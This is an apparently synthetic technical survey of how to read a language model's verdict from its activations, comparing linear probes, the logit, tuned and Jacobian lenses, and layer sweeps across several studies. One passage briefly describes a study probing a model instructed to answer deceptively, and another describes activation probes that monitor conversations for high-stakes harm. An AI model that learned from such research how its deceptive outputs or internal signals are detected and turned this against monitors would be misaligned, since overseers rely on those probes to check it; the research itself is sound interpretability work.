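# Where to read a language model's verdict in its activations, and how much the choice changes the result

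## What it means to read a verdict from activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Many people now use such models to judge whether a factual claim is true, whether an email is spam, or which of two answers is better. A verdict is a judgement like these, with a fixed set of possible answers. The stated verdict is the one in the model's output, either in the text it writes or in the probabilities it gives to words like "yes" and "no". An internal reading is a verdict that a researcher decodes from the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes while producing its output.

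Reading a verdict from a model's activations requires choosing where in the network to look, and there are many options, because even a small model computes thousands of numbers for every word at every layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate decoder at each layer of four open models and found that their conclusions about how the models represent truth depended heavily on the layer. One of their test sentences, "The city of Paris is in France", illustrates the whole procedure.

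### From a sentence to probabilities

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here there is roughly one token per word, plus one for the full stop. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Poulis and colleagues study most closely, each vector has 4,096 entries.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. The design is a transformer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a running total. Every token has one vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer contains two modules, which act in turn:

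h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + Feedforward(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. At the token "France", it computes a weight for each token up to and including "France", multiplies a transformed copy of each token's vector by its weight, and adds up the results. A large weight on "Paris" would carry information about Paris into the vector at "France". The feedforward module works on each token separately. It compares the token's vector with a large set of learned patterns and adds a learned vector for each pattern that matches. Researchers have traced much of factual recall to this module. Modern models also rescale the vector before each module to keep its values in a stable range.

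Each module only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at layer 16 is the sum of the starting vector, 16 attention outputs and 16 feedforward outputs. What layer 5 adds is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a later module cancels it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

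Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the activation over "Paris" is the same whether the sentence ends in "France" or "Spain", and no decoder could tell from it whether the claim is true. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the whole input, and Poulis and colleagues read the last token for this reason. But the last position holds a verdict only if some attention module has brought there either the verdict itself or the information needed to compute it.

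### Two routes to one verdict

After the bare sentence about Paris, the output probabilities are for whatever text might follow a full stop, so they contain no verdict. To get a stated verdict, the researcher has to ask for one. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the claim and "Answer:" after it, so the next-token probabilities reflect the model's answer.

The usual summary is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The softmax total cancels in the subtraction, so this difference equals the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), and a positive value means "yes". In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) take the highest logit among several spellings of each word, since "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens. In *The Geometry of Truth*, the source of the city sentences, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compare "TRUE" with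 "FALSE" and move the cutoff until half of the statements count as true, which gained them a few percentage points.

The other route needs no question. The researcher runs the bare sentence, stores the activation h from one chosen place, and repeats this for many statements with known truth values. A linear probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w · (h − mean))

Here "mean" is the average activation over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one per entry of h. The dot product multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 gives 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, while the language model stays fixed. The resulting w is a truth direction, the direction in activation space along which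 the probe separates true from false. Poulis and colleagues had 1,594 examples of the simplest city statements. They trained on 1,116 and tested on the remaining 478.

A probe finds whatever pattern in the activations best predicts the researcher's labels, and that pattern may not be the model's own verdict.

Most studies score either route by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the reader ranks nearly every pair backwards, so its scores are a reliable signal with the wrong sign.

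### The decisions behind one reading

A readout requires six decisions: the layer, the module, the token position, how to pool several tokens into one vector, the type of probe, and the threshold that turns a score into a verdict. The first three make up the readout point. Published studies differ considerably in these choices.

| Decision | Poulis and colleagues | Marks and Tegmark | Tyagi and Heimersheim |
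|---|---|---|---|
| Task and model | True or false statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | True or false statements, LLaMA-2-13B | Spam detection, Gemma-2-9B |
| Layer | All 32 | 15 | 20 |
| Module | Residual stream | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Token position | Last token of the prompt | Full stop after the statement | Whole email or its last token |
| Pooling | None | None | Mean, maximum or softmax-weighted average |
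| Probe | Logistic, no constant term | Logistic, difference of means, and an unsupervised method | Linear, sparse-feature, cosine and attention probes |
| Threshold | None (AUROC) | Score of zero | None (AUROC), or a cutoff that 1% of negatives pass |

Layer numbers are not directly comparable across models of different sizes, so researchers usually compare relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Layer 20 has a relative depth of 0.48 in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and 0.71 in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28. Whether two models have completed the same processing at equal relative depth still has to be tested. Tyagi and Heimersheim probed only one layer per model and list this as a limitation, because nobody knows the best layer for a concept beforehand.

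A probe on the residual stream reads the sum of everything the network has added up to that point, while a probe on a single attention or feedforward output reads only what that module has just added.

The position of the "last token" depends on the prompt. It is at the end of the statement for the bare Paris sentence, but at the end of "Answer:" for the version with a question, where the model is about to reply. Changing the prompt can therefore move the readout point unintentionally.

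Pooling matters when the signal may lie anywhere in a longer text. Mean pooling averages the activations of all tokens, which dilutes a signal present in only a few. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each entry across tokens, which preserves a brief signal but also lets in outliers. No rule is best in every case. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of corporate sustainability topics, found that last-token reading did best on environmental content and max pooling did best on social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that max pooling did worse than last-token reading in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. That experiment fitted the direction at the last token and then used it to score every token, so the loss shows a mismatch between training and scoring positions, not how a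 direction fitted on all the tokens would have done.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies both a linear probe and a three-layer neural network to the same final-token activations. A more flexible probe, such as the neural network, can pick up patterns that a linear probe's weighted sum misses. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it may also compute the answer itself from loosely related features, or fit noise. They recommend simple probes and a control with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

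The choice of threshold can overturn a result. Halving every score in the four-statement example above leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 then classifies every statement as false. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026), the medical model MedGemma-27B separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.921, yet at the default threshold it identified none of the normal ones. A tuned threshold may not work on other data either. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a threshold tuned on one style of medical text failed on others even where the AUROC held up.

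A study that compares a trained probe with a model's uncalibrated "yes" or "no" will overstate what the activations add, because training gives the probe a sensible cutoff, while the stated verdict normally comes with whatever cutoff the model happens to have. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), most of the apparent advantage of probes was already present in the model's output scores, and shifting the cutoff recovered it without internal access. The remaining advantage was between 0.008 and 0.076 AUROC.

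### What a successful reading supports

Suppose that a probe separates true from false city statements almost perfectly at layer 16. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, a study of models that grade other models' answers, keep apart three claims that somebody might draw from a result like this:

1. Decodability: a reader can predict the label from the activation.
2. Causal influence: changing the activation changes the model's output.
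3. Causal use: the model relied on this information when it formed its verdict.

A probe score supports only the first claim. Barez and colleagues point out that the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the label, and that even when the information is there, later layers may never read it. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so we should expect it to contain some information that later layers don't use.

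In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth probe relies on the same features that drive the model's answers. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer deceptively, and a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. They ranked these features twice, by how strongly the probe weighted them and by how strongly the model's "True" minus "False" margin responded to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features near the top of both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6% and deleting random features flipped 1%. On held-out data, deleting the shared features flipped 12% of answers and deleting the probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so there is better evidence that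 the shared features matter more than there is for how much more.

Marks and Tegmark similarly found that two whole directions could classify Spanish–English translation statements about equally well but differ greatly in how much they changed a model's output. They built one probe by logistic regression and the other by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They then added each direction to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B and measured how far the output moved towards "TRUE", on a scale where 1 matches a true statement. With both probes trained on city statements, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13.

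Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes read them poorly. A difference-of-means direction that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely versus unlikely text was a poor truth classifier overall but still scored 0.70 in the same test, perhaps because likelihood and truth are closely correlated in those statements. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping middle-layer tokens changed the answer, although probes could recover little of the count from them. At the final layer, probes could easily decode the count from the object tokens, but swapping those tokens had no effect on the answer.

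Showing that a model uses an activation to reach its verdict is even harder than showing that the activation can influence the verdict. An edit such as patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, shows that later layers respond to the change, but not that the model ordinarily reaches its verdict that way. Barez and colleagues note that an edit can disturb several features at once or work through pathways that the model does not normally rely on. An edit that changes nothing is also inconclusive, because a network may hold the same information in several places, and removing one copy may have no effect. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim decodability and causal influence for their judge models and leave causal use open. Across 39 of those judges, the depth at which an edit first flipped the verdict was almost uncorrelated with how much a probe improved on the stated verdict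 (a rank correlation of 0.06), which is some evidence that decodability and causal influence are separate properties.

### True statements and correct answers

A probe's reading also depends on what its labels mean, and a small change to the labels can matter as much as a change of layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached 62% to 75% accuracy, while those trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

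The most common inconsistency in defining verdicts on truth is over whether the statement being judged comes from the researcher or the model. When a researcher gives the model the statement "The city of Paris is in France", its truth doesn't depend on what the model does. If the researcher instead asks which country Paris is in and the model writes "France", the label records whether the model's answer was right. Marks and Tegmark exclude this second case from their definition of truth, and Poulis and colleagues treat it as a separate line of research.

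The two tasks offer different places to read. For a given statement, the natural place is its end. For a written answer, there are several candidates, which serve different purposes. The probes in *No Answer Needed* (2025) use only the question, before any answer exists, so they can predict success but cannot check a particular answer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) compares probes at the last token of the text with probes at a later token, where the model evaluates the answer as true or false. A layer and position that work well for one of these tasks may work poorly for another.

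Written answers add a further ambiguity, because a model can also judge what it has written. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates objective correctness, which an outside source determines, from self-judgement, which is whether the model afterwards calls its answer correct. The two usually agree, so a probe trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels could be tracking either. The cases that can show which one it tracks are correct answers that the model calls wrong and wrong answers that it calls correct.

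## What middle and final layers hold

There are good reasons to read a verdict from the last layer. It is the layer closest to what the model will say, and every model has one. It also comes with a ready-made reader, because the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits is

(u(yes) − u(no)) · norm(h_final)

where u(yes) and u(no) are the unembedding matrix's rows for the two words and "norm" is the final rescaling. When the model is about to answer, its stated verdict therefore lies along a known direction, and nobody has to train a probe to find it.

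Some answers also emerge late. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, describes GPT-2 processing a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top candidate only in the very last layers, so a reading from the middle layers would have missed it.

### What can happen to a judgement on the way out

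The last layer is convenient only for reading the stated verdict, at the point where the answer is due. Elsewhere, training shapes the last layer only to give a high probability to the right next token. After "The city of Paris is in France." that token may well be a line break, which is about as likely if the sentence ends in "Spain". Whether the claim was true may still matter for predicting later tokens. Attention reads the vectors that enter a layer, and no layer follows the last one, so any information that later tokens use from the full stop has to be in an earlier layer.

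A judgement that was easy to read in the middle layers may therefore be harder to read in the final ones, where it may shrink to a small difference between two vectors. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) links this to neural collapse, in which the final layers of a network pull all examples of a class towards their average. In a language model the class would be the next token, so the vectors for a true and a false sentence could end up close together if a line break is the likely next token after both.

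The judgement may also become mixed with wording in the later layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews research finding that the correlation between a multilingual model's representations in different languages rises until about three-quarters depth and then falls. This suggests that the last quarter of the model partly prepares words in a particular language.

Or the judgement may stay intact but lie along a different direction. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) found that in many recent open-weight models, the activation's direction changes very little through the middle layers and then changes sharply at the final layer. In those models, even the second-to-last layer's activation may be a poor guide to the final layer's.

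The network computes its final activations entirely from the middle ones, so across all tokens the final activations cannot contain any information about the input that the middle ones lack. Later layers can move information to another token, discard it, or make it easier or harder for a weighted sum to extract. Nothing above shows whether the middle layers contain more information in total than the final ones.

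### Three lenses

Unlike a probe, a lens needs no labelled examples because it reuses the model's own final rescaling, unembedding matrix U and softmax. The three main lenses differ in what they do to the middle-layer activation h before these last steps.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, does nothing to it:

softmax(U · norm(h))

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the logit lens leaves out everything the later layers will add to h. It therefore assumes that the middle layers already use the same coordinates as the last one. nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect this: a network that adds to a running total can easily leave it unchanged, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. But nostalgebraist also pointed out that a network could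 rotate the vector at every layer, which would preserve all the information and make the lens useless.

The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top word was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By contrast, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. If such a bias favours "yes" whatever the input, the sign of "yes" minus "no" is a poor guide to the model's verdict, although the difference may still rank examples well.

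The tuned lens first applies a matrix A and adds a vector b:

softmax(U · norm(A·h + b))

Belrose and colleagues fit A and b separately for each layer, without truth labels, so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. They assume that one map per layer is good enough for every prompt. The fitted lens removed most of the bias and predicted the final output much better than the logit lens did. A map fitted at one layer also worked at neighbouring layers with only a small loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss grew as the statistics of the two layers became less similar (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78), which suggests that the coordinates mostly change gradually.

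The weakness of the tuned lens is that it trains a map to predict the model's final output from a layer's activations. If most questions mentioning France have the answer "yes", the map can learn to output "yes" as soon as "France" appears, before the model has made any comparison.

The Jacobian lens replaces the fitted map with a derivative. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*:

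softmax(U · norm(J·h))

J is an averaged Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes to a middle-layer activation affect the final activation. Each column comes from changing one entry of the middle-layer activation by a tiny amount, running the rest of the network, and dividing the resulting change in each entry of the final activation by that amount. The Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, and over the effects on the current token and all later ones. The lens relies on the average effect of small changes being a good guide to what the whole activation contributes. It covers only concepts that the vocabulary can express in a single token.

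The Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens when J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that this happens at the last layer, where both lenses return the model's own output. But by default, Gurnee and colleagues compute derivatives only up to the second-to-last layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

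Apart from the rescaling and the constant b, each lens is a linear probe whose weights come from the model instead of from labels. Let u be the row for "true" minus the row for "false". The logit lens scores h along u, the tuned lens along Aᵀu and the Jacobian lens along Jᵀu, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

### A two-number example

Suppose an activation has only two entries, leaving aside the rescaling. In the middle of the network they are (c, t), where t is positive for true claims and negative for false ones, and c is something irrelevant, such as wording style. One true claim gives (−0.5, +1). Later layers swap the two entries, so the final activation is (+1, −0.5). The output depends on the first entry of the final activation, where a positive value means "true".

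| Reader | Activation | Weights on the two entries | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Final (+1, −0.5) | (1, 0) | +1 | True |
| Logit lens | Middle (−0.5, +1) | (1, 0) | −0.5 | False |
| Jacobian lens | Middle (−0.5, +1) | (0, 1) | +1 | True |
| Probe trained in the middle | Middle (−0.5, +1) | (0, 1) | +1 | True |
| The same probe at the end | Final (+1, −0.5) | (0, 1) | −0.5 | False |

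The logit lens applies the output weights before the swap, so it reads the wording. The Jacobian of a swap is the swap itself, so the Jacobian lens gives the weights (0, 1), the same weights a probe would learn from labelled examples. A tuned lens would learn the same map here, because the later layers only perform the swap.

The last row shows the risk of moving a probe between layers. The final activation still contains the truth value, and a new probe trained there would learn (1, 0) and give the right answer. So when a probe fails at a layer it wasn't trained on, that doesn't show the information is gone.

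The Jacobian lens fails on a slightly different example, in which the model answers either "Is this correct?" or "Is this wrong?" and a middle entry q is +1 for the first question and −1 for the second. The output should then be q × t. Its derivative with respect to t is q, which averages to zero if the two questions are equally common, and its derivative with respect to q also averages to zero. The Jacobian lens therefore reads nothing, while a probe for t in the middle works perfectly.

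Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) work out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* when an average derivative is a good summary. If f(h) is the average final activation that follows from h, and the activations have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line fit to f. In one dimension, if f(h) = h³ and h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope of the best line are both 3. If h can only be −1 or +1, the average derivative is still 3, but the best line has slope 1. A feature that separates true from false may be closer to the second case, with two clusters of values and little in between.

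Even the best line misses any curvature in f, as in the example with two questions. Yan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink in layers closer to the output. They suggest this is why the Jacobian lens fails in early layers.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) derives another bias in the lens, which favours directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer and has a similar effect across tokens and contexts. The lens may therefore miss a judgement that the model uses only in one kind of prompt.

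### A middle band and a late band

Gurnee and colleagues used their lens to map what Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds at each depth. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. In one test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the activation at "ook", partway through "crookedly". In the middle layers, the top words included "fruit" and "imagine", and then "orange". In the final layers, the lens showed "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

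Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into three bands. Up to about layer 38, the readings are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to 92, they correspond to concepts that the model could report but may not be about to say. Gurnee and colleagues call this band the workspace, after a theory of human consciousness. The last few layers form a "motor" band, which is tied to the next token.

Several measurements support the division. The lens's top word almost never matches the model's next token in the early layers, matches it slightly more often in the middle, and then abruptly begins to match it closely at the end. In the middle layers, the same word tends to stay on top from one token to the next, as expected for a topic or judgement, while at both ends it changes with each token. The lens's scores also begin to concentrate on a few words about a third of the way through the layers. When Gurnee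 and colleagues compared the lens directions at every pair of layers, the layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a small late one. They caution that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

All these measurements rely on the lens, so the early boundary could be the depth at which the lens starts to work. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a modified version, the R-Lens, that limits the build-up of errors and gives cleaner readings in earlier layers. This suggests that the boundary is at least partly due to the lens.

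Gurnee and colleagues also have one piece of evidence that does not depend on the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two countries. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This makes it more likely that something in the model really changes at that depth. They have no comparable test for the boundary at layer 92, which they describe as "somewhat post-hoc". Next-token predictions also sometimes appear in the middle band.

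They also compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out an unstated intermediate step. On one prompt, the answer was "red" and the intermediate step was Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate steps best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worse than the other two. The tuned lens was best at matching the model's next-token probabilities, and the Jacobian lens was worst. The tuned lens is therefore the best of the three for predicting the model's output early, but not for identifying the intermediate steps it uses.

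It is less clear that verdicts pass through this middle band. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers. Multi-step reasoning performance fell to near zero under the heaviest version of this removal, but the model could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical and answer multiple-choice knowledge questions almost as well as before. Those are verdicts in the sense used here, so the model evidently did not need the removed directions to reach them. The lens also covers little of what an activation contains. Lens directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's vector, although that part was responsible for nearly all of the model's ability to name the concept.

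A linear probe can read information that the Jacobian lens misses. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about which of four directions to move in on a grid. They used the lens as a classifier by picking the direction whose word it scored highest. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, this had a balanced accuracy of 26.6%, where guessing gives 25%. A linear probe at the same layer reached 80% at positions where the lens gave high probability to direction words in general. They could therefore use the lens to find where the model was dealing with directions, but not to identify which direction it favoured.

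### An outside review and a failed replication

Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public review of the work. The reviewer's group reproduced several findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted to only 25 prompts. The reviewer accepts that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use, and was most convinced by experiments in which swapping an unstated intermediate concept changed the final answer.

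The reviewer criticizes the lens as imprecise. Many concepts have no single-token name, an average over ordinary text will be noisy, and false positives are likely, so the reviewer recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer also suggests why the lenses differ. A map fitted to the final output learns everything that usually follows from an activation, including conclusions that later layers have not yet computed, while a derivative describes the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation.

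In a separate test, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More data did not help. Leaving out the first tokens of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's early-layer readings up to twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer tested.

That result is compatible with the findings on Claude, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token. It is harder to reconcile those findings with the lens's worse performance on tokens one to five places ahead, where averaging over later positions should have helped. This is good evidence against assuming that the lens will improve on the logit lens in any given model, particularly a small one. It is little evidence about the bands, because the test did not look for unstated intermediate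 steps and the logit lens already works fairly well on GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a comparable middle band.

### Why middle layers might do well

The lens results describe what a few models hold at different depths. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) propose a more general account based on compression. They found that some middle layer beat the last one in nearly every task on a benchmark of text representations, and looked for a property of the layers that might explain it.

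Their main measure is an entropy. They take the activations of all the tokens in a prompt and calculate what share p of the total variation lies along each independent direction. The entropy is then

S = −Σ p · log p

If the variation is split equally among four directions, the entropy S is 1.39. If one direction accounts for 97% of it and the other three for 1% each, S is 0.17. Low entropy means the tokens' vectors differ mostly along a few directions, which Skean and colleagues interpret as compression.

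In Pythia, a family of models that predict text from left to right, the entropy falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the last layers. The dip deepens during training and is deeper in bigger models. On this account, the middle layers discard local detail and keep the gist, and the last layers bring back the detail needed to choose an exact word.

Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to left-to-right prediction. Their best evidence comes from image models. AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, has the same dip and performs best in its middle layers, while four image models with other training objectives improve all the way to the last layer.

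The account is still a hypothesis. The evidence is correlational, and Skean and colleagues leave the cause of the compression to future work. Compression also cannot fully explain their results for BERT, which reads text in both directions, and Mamba, which uses a different architecture. Middle layers beat the last one in both models, even though BERT shows little compression and Mamba has a fairly flat curve.

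Low entropy may not mean that information has been lost. Belrose and colleagues found that two unusually large entries appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the statistics of later layers. A few such entries would lower the entropy even if the rest of the activation stayed the same. Skean and colleagues found that the entropy drops mainly where a module's output joins the residual stream, which would fit this explanation as well as their own.

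Other researchers describe the middle layers as unusually rich, which seems to contradict Skean and colleagues' description. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* cites findings that intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which activations vary, rises and then falls with depth. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) attributes this pattern to two competing pressures, since a model must first build a full representation of its input and then reduce it to a prediction of the next token. Both descriptions can be true because Skean and colleagues' entropy measures how much the tokens within one prompt differ, while intrinsic dimension usually measures how much activations differ across many inputs. A layer could represent each prompt compactly and still keep many prompts distinct.

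Another explanation, the tunnel effect, is that the middle layers make the classes linearly separable and the later layers only compress the result, which harms performance on unfamiliar data.

These explanations imply different results for probes. If later layers only move a judgement to new coordinates, as in the two-number example, a new probe trained at the last layer should do as well as one trained in the middle. Under the tunnel effect, the last-layer probe should do well on familiar data and worse mainly in transfer. If the last layers discard whatever isn't needed to predict the next token, the probe should do worse even on familiar data, except where the model is about to state its verdict.

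## Layer sweeps on labelled data

In a layer sweep, a researcher trains a new probe at every layer on the same labelled examples and compares the scores. Because each layer gets its own probe, a drop in scores over the last layers suggests that more than the coordinates has changed.

### Accuracy by depth

Skean and colleagues tested each layer of models from several families, including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark of text representations, such as classifying texts, grouping similar ones and reordering search results. The best middle layer beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average, and it was often about halfway through the network.

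Part of a gain like this comes from choosing the best layer after seeing the scores. Suppose 32 layers are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test has 300 examples. Chance would typically shift each measured accuracy by about 2.3 points, and the best of 32 independent measurements would be nearly 5 points too high on average. Real layers are tested on the same examples and share much of their activation, so they tend to make the same errors, which makes this overestimate smaller. It is unlikely to explain a gain of 16%, but it could explain much of a gain of 2%.

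Odonnat and colleagues, in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, reduce this problem by also testing one fixed place in every model. They ran over 54,000 probe evaluations on nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The evaluations covered 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. For each text, they averaged the activations of all its tokens, and they trained a logistic regression on these averages. They read eight places in each layer, including the residual stream, the outputs of the attention and feedforward modules, and the outputs of the two normalization steps that rescale the vector before each module.

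The nine models averaged between 55.5% and 61.5% accuracy across the tasks when read from the last layer's residual stream. Reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points, an average gain of half a point. Reading the output of the second normalization at the same depth improved every model, by 2.44 points on average. Odonnat and colleagues picked 60% after seeing where the best layers were, so the results at that depth are slightly inflated. The best depth for the second normalization was about 70% in Qwen3 and close to 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

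The second normalization matters more than 40% of the network's depth, although it only rescales vectors. It takes the residual stream just after attention has added to it, divides each token's vector by its overall size, and multiplies each entry by a fixed learned weight. This adds no information about the text, so the gain must come from making the existing information easier to use. Normalization may help because the vectors are averaged over tokens. In a plain average, a token whose vector is ten times as long as the others counts ten times as much, and normalization removes that difference. If this is the main reason, the gain should be smaller for a probe that reads a single token, as most truth probes do.

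A label such as a news article's topic or a review's sentiment describes the text, and the model can represent it without checking any claim, so it is also not a verdict in the sense used here. The results are therefore weak evidence about where a model represents that a claim is true, though they are good evidence that middle layers provide useful general features and that their advantage over the last layer is modest in recent models.

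In the same study, Odonnat and colleagues tested the tunnel effect more directly, though in image models. The tunnel effect is the idea that a model's last layers work well on familiar data but badly on unfamiliar data. They trained probes on clean images and tested them on versions with blur, noise or snow. As the corruption got worse, the gain from reading somewhere other than the last layer's residual stream grew, and the best depth moved earlier. The gain was also larger on datasets that were harder for the models in general (a rank correlation of 0.87). A layer that looks only slightly worse on familiar data may therefore be much worse on unfamiliar data.

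### Two sweeps for judgements

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as those about medical problems. For Llama-3.3-70B, they chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o. They split the training data into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. In a later sweep, performance peaked at layer 30 and then declined slowly, and they kept layer 31.

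The resulting probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on six external datasets. McKenzie and colleagues repeated the procedure for two other models, trying only every fifth layer, and reached 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B. They didn't use the external datasets to choose the layer, so the scores are free of the winner-picking bias. But the sweep covered only synthetic conversations, so we can't tell from it whether another layer would have done better on the external datasets.

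The second sweep covers models that reason at length before answering. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as they worked on hard mathematics problems, to predict whether the final answer would be right. To choose a layer, the researchers scored probes only on the middle part of each solution and compared only problems of similar difficulty. Otherwise, a probe could score well early on just by detecting that a problem is hard, or at the end because the model has already committed to an answer.

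The scores formed a broad plateau in the upper-middle layers. Both models have 36 layers and peaked at layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.726 (95% interval 0.708 to 0.745) for the smaller model and 0.712 (0.693 to 0.730) for the larger. These intervals overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. Another measure, the amount of label information a probe can use, peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger. Subhnil and colleagues also tried reading 2, 3, 5 or 8 adjacent layers together and chose layers 23 and 24, because adding a third made no clear difference.

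A positioning error makes this plateau slightly less convincing. The stored token positions did not account for padding, so each reading was taken up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the solutions, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier step. This adds noise at every layer, which could hide real differences between layers.

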